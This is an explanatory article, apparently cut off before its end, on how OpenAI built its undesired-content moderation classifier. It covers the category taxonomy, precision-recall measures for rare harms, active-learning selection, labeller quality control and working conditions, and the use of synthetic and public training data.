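# Active learning and synthetic data in OpenAI's undesired-content classifier

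## What the classifier detects and how its success is measured

An undesired-content classifier estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful in some defined way. Companies that sell access to language models run these classifiers on both customers' inputs and the models' outputs. They want some assurance that their models don't produce text their policies forbid, and some customers, such as those building educational products, need tighter control than others. The classifier therefore has to score all the text that passes through, almost all of which is harmless.

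On 10 August 2022, OpenAI began using such a classifier in the Moderation endpoint, a free service for developers. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced the release in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by the same eight OpenAI researchers, gives the fullest account of how they defined the categories, gathered and labelled text, and trained and tested the model. OpenAI released the paper alongside the service, and it appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in June 2023.

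A developer who sends text to the endpoint receives a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, a yes-or-no verdict for each category, and one overall flag. In its current guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The developer decides whether to remove flagged text, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. At first, the free service covered only text from OpenAI's own models. One early user, Inworld, used it to keep its AI characters appropriate for their audiences.

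Markov and colleagues name three obstacles to building the classifier. First, there is no agreed list of what counts as undesired content, so the builders had to write their own categories and rule on many borderline cases before anyone could label text consistently. Second, public datasets of harmful text differ greatly from production traffic, the text that customers send to OpenAI's models and receive from them. The public examples are mostly short and often come from Twitter or Wikipedia, while production texts are usually much longer and often include examples that show the model what to do. Third, some kinds of harm are very rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

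At that second rate, a person labelling prompts at random would read almost 5,900 for every hateful threat, which is why the builders let the model help choose what people label. A category's prevalence, meaning its share of a body of text, is hard to estimate when it is this low. A random sample of production text elsewhere in the same paper gave 0.09% for self-harm and 0.03% for hateful threats, roughly double the other figures. The design of that experiment implies a sample of about 6,000 texts, and 0.03% of that is about two texts.

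### The categories

The taxonomy has five top-level categories. Markov and colleagues split three of them into numbered grades, where a higher number means more serious content and zero means safe.

| Category | Undesired | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | S1: erotic content with nothing illegal in it; S2: sexual acts that could be illegal in real life; S3: sexual content involving minors | S0: non-erotic or contextual content, such as medical text or sex education |
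| Hateful (H): abuse of a group, or of people for belonging to it | H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements; H2: threats or calls for violence | H0.a: neutral statements about group identity; H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
| Violence (V) | V1: threats or support for violence; V2: extremely graphic violence | V0: neutral depictions of violence in context |
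| Self-harm (SH) | Graphic descriptions of self-harm, or support for it | No separate grade |
| Harassment (HR) | Content that could torment or annoy real people, or make harassment more likely | No separate grade |

The classifier produces eight scores, one for each top-level category and one each for S3, H2 and V2. The milder grades are not scored separately. A text can belong to several categories at once, so a threat against a religious group would count as H, H2 and V. The public endpoint offered only seven of the eight scores at launch because OpenAI was still working on harassment.

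The grades exist partly because the same label can cover very different things. A call to kill every member of a group and a claim that its members are dishonest are both hateful, but a platform may want to respond to them differently. The grades also help labellers agree. If the only choices were "hateful" and "not hateful", one labeller might flag only threats while another flagged stereotypes too; H1 classes stereotypes as undesired. Two careful labellers could also easily disagree about a news article that quotes a racist speech, which H0.b classes as safe. Markov and colleagues write that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement, but they don't report disagreement rates with and without them.

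No set of definitions can settle whether a text is acceptable in its context. This taxonomy labels "I will kill you" as violence, though the sentence may be perfectly acceptable in a crime novel. The developers also acknowledge that much of their data came from a US-centred context and that they designed the categories to fit it. This is clearest in grade S2, whose definition of illegal sexual activity most closely matches US law. The developers advise others to examine the taxonomy critically before using it and to adapt it to their own setting.

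OpenAI's current model has 13 categories. They include all eight of the original outputs in some form, plus threatening harassment, statements of intent to self-harm, instructions for self-harm, advice on committing illicit acts, and illicit advice that also involves violence or weapons. OpenAI added the two illicit categories in September 2024 with a model based on GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). That model also accepts images for six of the categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a training process that still combines production text, active learning, expert labelling and synthetic data.

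Some of the original category definitions have also changed. The current definition of hate lists the characteristics it protects, including race and caste. Abuse of other groups counts as harassment, and OpenAI gives chess players as an example. Violence now covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, and the published definition has no exception like V0 for neutral depictions. The category for sexual content involving minors still applies only to text. For images, OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate classifier, one of the tools described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026).

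Another way to handle the lack of agreed categories is to let each developer write their own policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers models that take a policy as input and classify text against it. Developers then don't have to share one taxonomy, but someone still has to decide how to distinguish quoting a statement from endorsing it.

### The model

The 2022 classifier is a small GPT, a language model already trained to predict the next word on a large body of text. Such a model turns text into a long list of numbers, which its final layer converts into a prediction. Markov and colleagues replaced that layer with eight small networks, or heads, one for each category. Each head passes the list through 256 intermediate units and produces a single score. They then trained the model on labelled examples for up to three passes through the data. They also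 considered one deeper network with eight outputs, but found that separate heads needed fewer parameters and reduced interference between categories. In a shared network, an adjustment that improves the violence score can disturb the self-harm score. Separate heads prevent this in the last layers, though the categories still share the rest of the model. Because the classifier produces only scores and cannot write text, they consider it very unlikely to leak the customer data used in training.

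### Measuring success when harm is rare

Accuracy, the most familiar measure of a classifier, is the share of cases it gets right, and it is close to useless for rare harms. If 170 of 1,000,000 prompts contain hateful threats, in line with the 0.017% that OpenAI observed, a program that never flags anything is 99.98% accurate but finds none of the threats.

A classifier that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts would find 153 threats, miss 17, and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 99.0%, lower than that of the program that does nothing. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they checked their labellers' work. Simple agreement with an auditor could be very high merely because nearly every text was safe.

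Accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed harmful texts and false alarms, which recall and precision measure separately. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 153 out of 170, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 153 out of roughly 10,150, or 1.5%. A reviewer would have to open about 66 flagged texts to find each harmful one. This wastes money, and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that people who face too many false alarms may start to miss the true ones.

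The link between precision and prevalence is exact. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes it as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{FPR}/r}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall; FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of safe texts that the classifier wrongly flags; and r is the number of harmful texts divided by the number of safe ones. In the example r is about 0.00017, so dividing by it turns a false positive rate of 1% into a very large number. If harmful and safe texts were equally common, r would be 1 and the same classifier would have a precision of 98.9%. To reach even 50% precision on the million prompts without losing recall, it could wrongly flag only about one safe prompt in 6,500.

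These figures all depend on a fixed threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but usually causes more false alarms. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it, AUPRC, summarizes the curve in one number. A classifier that ranks every harmful text above every safe one has an AUPRC of 1. OpenAI reports most of its classifier's results as AUPRC.

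AUROC, a well-known alternative to AUPRC, is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It does not depend on prevalence, so it can make a weak classifier look good. A false positive rate of 1% is barely visible on the plot, but in the example above it produced 10,000 false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued on similar grounds that ROC plots can mislead readers when one class greatly outnumbers the other.

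*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rarity of a class does not in itself make AUPRC a better measure than AUROC, although many researchers have concluded that it does. When a better model swaps a harmful text with the safe one ranked just above it, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap occurs, whereas AUPRC rises more when it occurs near the top of the ranking. AUPRC therefore suits a review team that has time to read only the highest-scoring texts. It is a poorer guide for a provider whose main worry is missing harmful texts that get low scores.

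McDermott and colleagues also found a fairness problem with AUPRC. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose whichever change most improved overall AUPRC. The ranking improved for the first group but got worse for the second in the more realistic version of the simulation. The same pattern appeared in real datasets where prevalence differed widely between groups, but results were mixed in the others. A hate classifier could plausibly have this problem if texts that mention one group are hateful far more often than texts that mention another.

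The dependence on prevalence also makes AUPRC scores hard to compare between test sets with different shares of harmful text. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) notes that random guessing earns an AUPRC equal to that share. A score of 0.5 for hateful threats is no better than chance if half the test texts are threats, but nearly 3,000 times better than chance at the prevalence OpenAI observed. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) proves that even the worst possible ranking scores above zero, by an amount that depends only on prevalence, so a common category can dominate an average that includes rare ones.

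The ranking of Polish classifiers on real user traffic does not carry over to test sets with a much larger share of harmful text. *Baszta* (2026) cites results on real traffic, where only a few percent of inputs were harmful. Precision was 77.7% for Bielik Guard, 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. The paper's own test sets are 43.7% and 100% harmful. Broad detectors that raise many alarms do well on both, and false alarms are impossible on the second. Differences in taxonomy distort the comparison further. Some of the broader models also flag topics such as privacy and elections, so an alarm that is correct under a model's own policy can count as an error under another policy.

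## Choosing which production text to label, and labelling it consistently

Random samples contain few examples of the rarest harms, so OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps select the text that people label next. The developers repeatedly selected production text, sent it to labellers, retrained the classifier, and used the new version to select the next batch.

### The selection loop

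Each cycle starts with a large random sample of production traffic. Markov and colleagues mask anything that might identify a person, then score every text with their latest model. They then use three methods in parallel to select a much smaller set of these texts for labelling.

- The random route takes texts regardless of score. It keeps part of the training data close to what the classifier will meet in use.
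- The high-score route picks at random among texts that score above a threshold in some category. It supplies likely examples of rare harms.
- The uncertainty route takes the texts whose score in a category is closest to 0.5. This is uncertainty sampling, a method from the 1990s. A label usually teaches a model little if the model could already predict it with confidence.

The high-score and uncertainty routes have opposite weaknesses, which *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) describes for image searches in which a user looks for a rare kind of picture by marking ten at a time as relevant or irrelevant. Pictures that score near 0.5 are mostly irrelevant because irrelevant pictures are so common. The highest-scoring pictures are usually relevant but often resemble ones the user has already marked. The paper's rule starts just above 0.5 and works upwards, and it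 beat both simpler rules. OpenAI's high-score route doesn't go straight to the top scores either, which should reduce repetition.

Only random sampling can find harmful text that the classifier wrongly scores near zero. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a study of the social network, illustrates how much such text there may be. It reports 83.7% agreement with the labels that the network's moderation service had given to a set of 1,000 posts. In 1,000 random posts, however, it found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, which puts the service's recall at 22%. Checking only the posts that the service had labelled would not have revealed the ones it missed.

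Finally, OpenAI's developers pool the texts from all three routes and rebalance them using metadata (information about a text other than its wording), which they don't specify. They set the sampling weight in proportion to the square root of the number of texts, which probably means that a group's share of the batch grows with the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 texts would then get 10 times as many places as a group of 100, instead of the 100 times as many it would get under proportional sampling. The developers also changed the mix of routes over time, as traffic shifted and different categories needed work.

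### Labelling and quality control

Finding rare examples is of little use if people label them inconsistently. Markov and colleagues found that when instructions were vague, labellers fell back on their own judgement, and the resulting labels made it harder for the model to learn. So they wrote detailed definitions with many examples and minimised overlap between categories. They also held regular calibration sessions to review borderline texts and cases where outside labellers disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors, and made the instructions more specific after each session.

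Random audits would have consisted almost entirely of safe text. Instead, for each category, auditors check 10 texts that labellers marked as undesired and 10 that the model gives a probability above 50%. The first set exposes labellers' false alarms, and the second gives an idea of what they missed. Taking the auditor's label as correct, the developers then calculate an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

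$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For example, an auditor might uphold 9 of the 10 undesired labels and judge 8 of the 10 high-scoring texts undesired, 6 of which the labellers had flagged. That makes 15 correct flags, 1 false alarm and 2 misses, for an F1 of 0.91. If the auditor overturned one more flag, F1 would fall to 0.88. An audit this small can reveal a serious problem in a category, but it can't track slight changes in quality. It also overstates recall, because harmful texts that both the labellers and the model missed never enter the sample. Markov and colleagues don't report their labellers' scores.

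The developers use another check to find errors already in the training data. Periodically they split the data into two halves, train a separate model on each, and have each model score the half it has not seen, because a model can memorize the wrong labels it trained on. They flag texts where the prediction and label disagree, then audit a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample is mislabelled, labellers go through all the flagged texts again. This should catch scattered mistakes, but it is much weaker against a misreading that all the labellers share, since both models would learn it.

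Training labellers to agree can also suppress reasonable disagreement. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what was hate speech. They acknowledge that majority votes can erase minority views, and cite work in which text was classified at least as well when each labeller's judgement was kept separate as when majority votes were used. Their pipeline instead steers labellers towards the auditors' reading.

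### Consent and the labellers' conditions

Markov and colleagues write that they obtained consent from every customer whose data they used for training, and that customers can opt out. They don't describe how they asked. The customers are often companies that build products on OpenAI's models, so the customer who consented may not be the person who typed the text. The dataset OpenAI released contains none of the production text.

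The labellers worked for outside vendors. According to the same account, counsellors vetted them before they opted in, and they learned of the risks in advance. The vendors offered mental health support, and labellers could withdraw at any time. This account appears in the preprint but not in the shorter conference version.

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in *TIME* magazine, described harsher conditions at Sama, one of OpenAI's contractors. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled them, for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Three said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift,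 which would leave two to four minutes for each.

Sama disputed much of this. It put the workload at 70 passages per shift and pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and said workers had access to individual therapy. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could opt out without penalty. Sama ended the contracts early and delivered its last batch in March 2022.

OpenAI confirmed to *TIME* that Sama's workers contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. The dates and subjects fit the classifier behind the Moderation endpoint, but Perrigo mentions neither the endpoint nor the paper. Much of the text the workers labelled appeared to come from the internet, so they may not have labelled any of the production text that the selection loop chose. It is also unclear whether OpenAI used other labelling firms on the project.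 The reporting casts doubt on the paper's general assurances about labellers, but it doesn't show who labelled the data in the paper's experiments.

### The active learning experiment

To measure what active learning added, Markov and colleagues ran the same training procedure twice, once with their three-route selection and once with purely random selection. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, tested it on a validation set of about 5,500 production texts, and used it to score 500,000 more. They then chose about 2,000 of those for labelling and added them to the training data.

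For the same number of labelled texts, active learning found 10.1 to 22.3 times as many examples of each category as random sampling. About 40% of the texts it selected had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of the randomly sampled texts. Markov and colleagues report only percentages, so the counts below assume that the percentages cover all the texts labelled over three rounds, or about 6,000 in each run.

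| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Multiplier | Implied number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 and 1,532 |
| Hateful (H) | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 and 185 |
| Violence (V) | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 and 595 |
| Harassment (HR) | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 and 385 |
| Self-harm (SH) | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 and 111 |
| Sexual, minors (S3) | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 14 and 145 |
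| Hateful threats (H2) | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 and 40 |
| Graphic violence (V2) | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 15 and 256 |

The largest multiplier, 22.3 for hateful threats, is also the least certain because it compares about 40 texts with about two. If the random run had included one threat, the multiplier would have been about 40, and with four it would have been about 10. The multiplier for sexual content is far more reliable because it is based on many more texts.

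The random column is also slightly inconsistent. Its category shares add up to 3.30%, but 3.43% of the texts were not safe. Since a text can have several labels, the shares should add up to at least 3.43%. The gap is about eight texts, which makes little difference for sexual content but is four times the number of hateful threats.

Even with active learning, most of the hateful threats probably went unlabelled. OpenAI's two prevalence figures imply that 500,000 production texts would contain roughly 85 to 150 of them, and three rounds of active learning found about 40.

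A higher yield does not guarantee a better classifier. Selecting high-scoring texts is bound to raise the yield, even if those texts closely resemble ones the model already handles well. The validation results are better evidence of whether the classifier improved. Markov and colleagues plot AUPRC at each round and report that it improved more with active learning than with random sampling in every category. They put the improvement at up to tenfold for rare categories, but don't say which category improved that much or whether the baseline was the starting model or random sampling. Because AUPRC cannot exceed 1, the lower of the two scores must have been 0.1 or less.

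The validation set is another reason for caution about the rarest categories. If it was a purely random sample, it contained about two hateful threats and five cases of self-harm. With so few examples, AUPRC can change sharply when a single text changes rank. For example, if two threats rank 10th and 20th, AUPRC is about 0.10, but moving the higher one to first place raises it to about 0.55. Markov and colleagues may have added extra harmful text to the set, but they don't say so. They also ran each strategy only once, so we can't tell how much chance affected the results. Active learning's lead in all eight categories is hard to attribute to chance, but the size of the gain in the rarest ones could be far from tenfold.

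The experiment also can't show which of the three routes was responsible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, compared similar rules separately on ordinary text and image datasets that they had made unbalanced. In one test on classifying questions, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged equally over the classes) was 83.4% with random selection and 91.4% with selection of uncertain examples. It was only 71.1% with a rule called Most Likely, which resembles OpenAI's high-score route and also lost to random selection in most of their other text tests. If the same holds for harmful text, the high-score route may improve the model least, even though it contributes most to the yield.

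### Other tests on rare and harmful text

Selecting texts by the classifier's uncertainty also has problems. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) compared random sampling with eight active learning strategies on tasks where about 1% of the texts belonged to the target class. Each run began with 100 labelled texts, half of them from the target class, and added 100 more in each of ten rounds. They repeated every combination of task and strategy 25 times with DistilRoBERTa, a small language model.

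Uncertainty sampling beat random sampling at finding world news, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.52, but did worse at finding hate speech against religious groups, with 0.05 against 0.13. The best strategy for finding this hate speech reached only 0.19.

In a second version of the hate speech task, all the hateful examples in the starting set targeted Muslims. Silcock and Löwe measured how much of the hate speech against other religious groups the final classifier caught. It caught 2% after uncertainty sampling and 17% after random sampling. After discriminative active learning, a strategy that selects texts unlike those already labelled, it caught 55%.

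Uncertainty sampling fails because it relies on the classifier's scores. A classifier whose hateful training examples are all anti-Muslim gives other kinds of hate scores far below 0.5. Uncertainty sampling therefore passes these texts over, and the next classifier has the same gap. Discriminative active learning avoids this by training a second model to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then selecting the texts this model most confidently identifies as unlabelled. Of the 101 hateful texts it selected, 94 targeted the omitted groups. However, it also uses many labels on unusual but irrelevant texts, and its F1 on world news was only 0.58.

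A biased start did little harm in a similar news test, where every active learning strategy recovered 86% to 91% of the omitted topic. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the results differed because the classifier can separate some target classes better than others. Sports articles are easy to recognize after a few examples, whereas hate speech is much harder to define and detect.

OpenAI combined uncertainty sampling with two other routes, began with 6,000 examples instead of 100, and labelled 2,000 texts per round. These differences should help. The random route can in principle find kinds of harm that the classifier misses. But it is weak protection for the rarest harms, because even if all 2,000 texts in a round were random, fewer than one would be a hateful threat. Markov and colleagues call their strategy "quite simple" and say that limited computing power kept them from trying methods that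 select for diverse texts. They also don't report how well the classifier finds hate against different groups within a category, so their results would not show a gap like the one in Silcock and Löwe's tests.

Other recent results are mixed. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) used a method close to OpenAI's high-score route to collect 900 comments on LGBTQ+ news for two under-represented labels. The model improved, though 900 more labels might have helped however they were chosen. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four active learning rules on TikTok hate speech and found that none reliably beat random sampling, whether people or a language model supplied the labels.

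Google's advertising team reported a much larger benefit. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, looked for pairs of very similar ads that a model had labelled differently, and asked experts to judge them. They measured agreement between model and experts with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced ones, the larger of two models improved from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one, while the smaller model barely changed.

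It is unclear how much of this gain came from choosing better examples. The crowd workers' labels agreed only moderately with the experts' (0.59 and 0.41), and Krause and Chang did not have experts label randomly chosen ads for comparison. They also tested the models on ads from the same selection process, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary traffic.

Language models may now make it affordable to label random text instead of selecting which texts to label. In the TikTok study, 25,000 labels from a language model cost $29. At that price, it would cost roughly $270 to label about 235,000 random texts, enough to find 40 hateful threats at OpenAI's lower prevalence figure. Production texts are much longer than TikTok comments, so the real cost would be higher. False alarms would again be the bigger problem, because at a false positive rate of 1%, people would have to pick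 out the 40 threats from among about 2,350 wrongly flagged harmless texts.

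## Adding synthetic and public text where labelled examples are short

Active learning can only find harmful text that occurs in production traffic, and it works poorly while the classifier is too weak to recognize that text. OpenAI's developers filled the gaps with public datasets and synthetic data (training text generated by a language model or from a template). To decide what to add, they examined which words the classifier relied on.

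### Finding what the classifier had learned wrongly

Markov and colleagues noticed that their models might score the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples from HateCheck, a set of handwritten sentences for testing hate speech detectors, and 17 of the 21 were hateful. A model can classify most of these examples correctly just by treating the phrase as a sign of hate. The developers wanted the model to detect words such as "kill", even when misspelled, and to classify a warning about going to jail for threatening immigrants as safe.

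The developers searched for similar mistakes using input reduction. A program removes tokens (words or parts of words) from a training text one at a time until the score falls below 0.8. The remaining fragment shows which words kept the score high. On average, the program cut texts from 722.3 characters to 15.9, about 2% of their original length. The developers compared the fragments with keyword lists and results from outside moderation services, and estimated that about 97% of the fragments were unsafe.

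High scores therefore usually depended on words with some connection to harm, which doesn't mean that the classifier understood the context. A model that flagged every text containing a slur, including news reports and quotations, would also do very well on this test.

The developers reviewed the other 3% by hand. Some fragments contained irrelevant symbols, such as a full stop that raised the score. Others were nearly as long as the original text, which suggested that the model had memorized it. The model also handled disguised spellings badly. When one insult was written with spaces between its letters, the program reduced it to the last two letters.

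Input reduction only examines texts the developers already have. Before releasing a new version, they also did internal red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail. The red-teamers found that text containing "#" got high hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples came from datasets containing only tweets. The word "black" also raised scores for hate and violence, so the model had trouble distinguishing "I hate black cats!" from the same sentence about people. An earlier version confidently classified "black women." as hateful. The developers responded by adding synthetic examples and changing how much text they took from each source.

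### Generated examples and their labels

Markov and colleagues used synthetic text in four ways, which differed mainly in who or what decided whether each example was harmful.

The developers struggled to find any public data for self-harm and extremely graphic violence. They faced a cold start, with no labelled examples to train a first model or teach labellers. So they wrote prompt templates and had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, generate the texts. Their example template for self-harm has slots, filled at random, for details such as the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and the quality of the writing. One prompt asked for a forum post that had some errors and included the word "camera". It also banned the phrase "self-harm", which the classifier could otherwise have used as a shortcut. The developers then labelled the results, since a model doesn't always write what a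 prompt requests.

Some subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, the developers prompted a model with existing undesired examples to generate similar ones, then sent the output for labelling. They also inspected the output by hand, because a model that imitates a few examples can exaggerate any bias in them. They report a "nontrivial performance improvement" but give no figure.

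OpenAI used templates such as "[subject] is selfish" to reduce counterfactual bias, which is a change in score when only the group named in a sentence changes. The sentence was hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was a random object such as "black blanket". Because the subject determined the label, nobody had to judge each sentence.

To see why such pairs help, suppose a simplified classifier gives points to each word and flags any text that totals more than one point. If "selfish" and the names of groups appear only in hateful training text, it can give each of them 1.2 points without making a mistake. Once the training text includes a safe sentence about a selfish blanket, it can give "selfish" at most one point. It can still flag the hateful sentence by giving "selfish" and the group's name 0.6 points each, so that neither is enough on its own.

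However, these pairs don't force the model to lower the points it gives a group's name, because every sentence in them that names a group is hateful. The model also needs safe sentences about groups, such as the neutral statements in grade H0.a. "Black blanket" helps with the word "black" but not with "Latino". This limitation may be one reason the templates reduced the bias without eliminating it.

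Pairing has since become more elaborate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a training set that pairs each narrow kind of harmful prompt with a harmless kind that uses similar vocabulary. For example, prompts about committing arson are paired with prompts about investigating fires. The harmless prompts resemble requests that people might really make, unlike the earlier example of a selfish blanket. The smaller HaloGuard model reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, but that score reflects the whole training process, so it is weak evidence for pairing itself.

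Finally, OpenAI's developers tested whether a large amount of unreviewed synthetic data would help. They generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained, and labelled an output harmful if its prompt asked for harmful text or contained only harmful examples. Adding this data made the classifier worse, though they don't say by how much. Earlier studies had found benefits from similar data, but many of them started with very few labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels do more damage when a model already has many correct ones.

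### Making public labels useful for production text

Models trained on labelled public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's production traffic, where the text differs in length and form. Public labels may also follow different definitions of harm. The developers warn that adding academic data may hurt a classifier once it has enough properly labelled examples.

They tried to get more out of public data with domain adversarial training, which pushes a model to represent public and production text alike. It needs production text, but no labels for that text. The model has three parts. A feature extractor, $f_z$, turns each text into a list of numbers. A classification head, $f_c$, uses that list to predict the harm categories. A critic, $f_d$, turns the same list into a single number and tries to give public and production text different values. The critic's loss is the gap between its average outputs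 for the two sources:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_s} f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_t} f_d(f_z(x))\,\right|$$

Here $D_s$ is the public text, $D_t$ is the production text, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If the critic's output averages 0.6 on public text and 0.2 on production text, the loss is 0.4. The critic tries to increase this number while the feature extractor tries to reduce it:

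$$\min_{\theta_z,\theta_c}\left\{\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d}\mathcal{L}_d\right\}$$

The symbols $\theta_z$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_d$ stand for the adjustable weights of the three parts, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the classification error on labelled text. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The critic changes its weights to make the gap as large as it can.
2. The feature extractor and classification head change theirs to reduce the classification error plus λ times the gap.

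The developers set λ to 0.01, so a gap of 0.4 adds only 0.004 to the total loss. If the critic can no longer distinguish the sources, what the classification head learned from public labels is more likely to work on production text.

Multiplying all the critic's outputs by a large number would widen the gap even if the texts were no more different. To prevent this, the developers kept each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01. The largest gap it can then find approximates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. An older form of the method uses a critic that predicts which source a text came from. When the sources are too easy to tell apart, the feature extractor gets almost no signal about how to improve. Markov and colleagues found the Wasserstein version more stable.

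The method carries a risk when harm is much more common in one source than in the other. If a third of the public texts are hateful and hardly any production texts are, the two averages should differ. Forcing them together can blur the distinction between hateful and safe text.

### What each source of data added

Markov and colleagues compared three training sets. The first had about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and web pages that OpenAI had labelled. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the first, and the third added 60,000 labelled production texts to the second. The researchers trained models on each set with and without domain adversarial training, which also used 100,000 unlabelled production texts.

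The scores below are AUPRC on the production validation set, averaged over three training runs. "DAT" stands for domain adversarial training. The means in the bottom row are simple averages of the eight scores above them and do not appear in the paper.

| Category | Public | Public, DAT | + synthetic | + synthetic, DAT | + production | + production, DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
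| Hateful (H) | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence (V) | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment (HR) | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm (SH) | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual, minors (S3) | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Hateful threats (H2) | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
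| Graphic violence (V2) | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Mean | 0.385 | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.533 | 0.713 | 0.728 |

Adding synthetic examples without adversarial training improved the result for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, a gain the developers highlight. Six other categories also improved, but the result for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. The average rose by 0.073.

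With adversarial training, the same synthetic examples raised the average by only 0.001. The score for graphic violence improved, but hateful content fell from 0.491 to 0.476 and hateful threats from 0.643 to 0.577. Adversarial training on public data alone gave a higher average than adding synthetic data without adversarial training. The two methods may partly solve the same problem, since both discourage the classifier from relying on quirks of public datasets.

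Adding 60,000 production labels made a much larger difference, raising the average score by 0.255 without adversarial training and by 0.195 with it. Without adversarial training, the self-harm score rose from 0.086 to 0.621. Once the production labels were added, adversarial training helped little and slightly lowered the scores for sexual, hateful and violent content. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model could not find a representation that suited both sources very well.

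Because each set includes the previous one, the experiment can't show whether synthetic examples still help a classifier that has production labels. Testing that would require a model trained on only public and production text. The experiment also can't show how much of the synthetic gain came from simply having 69,000 more examples. The contents of the synthetic set are also unclear. The developers credit it with reducing bias about demographic groups, yet the largest gain, 0.187, was for sexual content involving minors. Sentences about selfish groups and blankets seem unlikely to explain that, so either the set contained other material or much of the gain was due to chance.

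The gain in one category and the loss in the other could be due to chance, because the validation set is the small one from the active learning experiment. If that set was a random sample, it contained only roughly nine hateful texts and 14 graphically violent ones. Repeating the training three times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run used the same validation texts.

### Later studies of generated harmful text

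Studies of other kinds of text support the idea that synthetic data helps most when real data is scarce. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, generated training examples in 11 languages for classifying sentiment, topic, intent and sarcasm. When very few examples were available, the generated ones worked about as well as human-labelled ones. With more examples, human-labelled data worked better because it was more varied and informative.

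Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) found in *GRAID* that checking the generated text also matters. They began with 600 real examples per class and used a language model to generate 600 more. A second system rewrote the examples, and another language model checked that each rewrite still belonged to its class and followed the instructions. Rewrites that failed went back for another attempt. The researchers added 1,200 successful rewrites per class and trained two classifiers on each of two public datasets.

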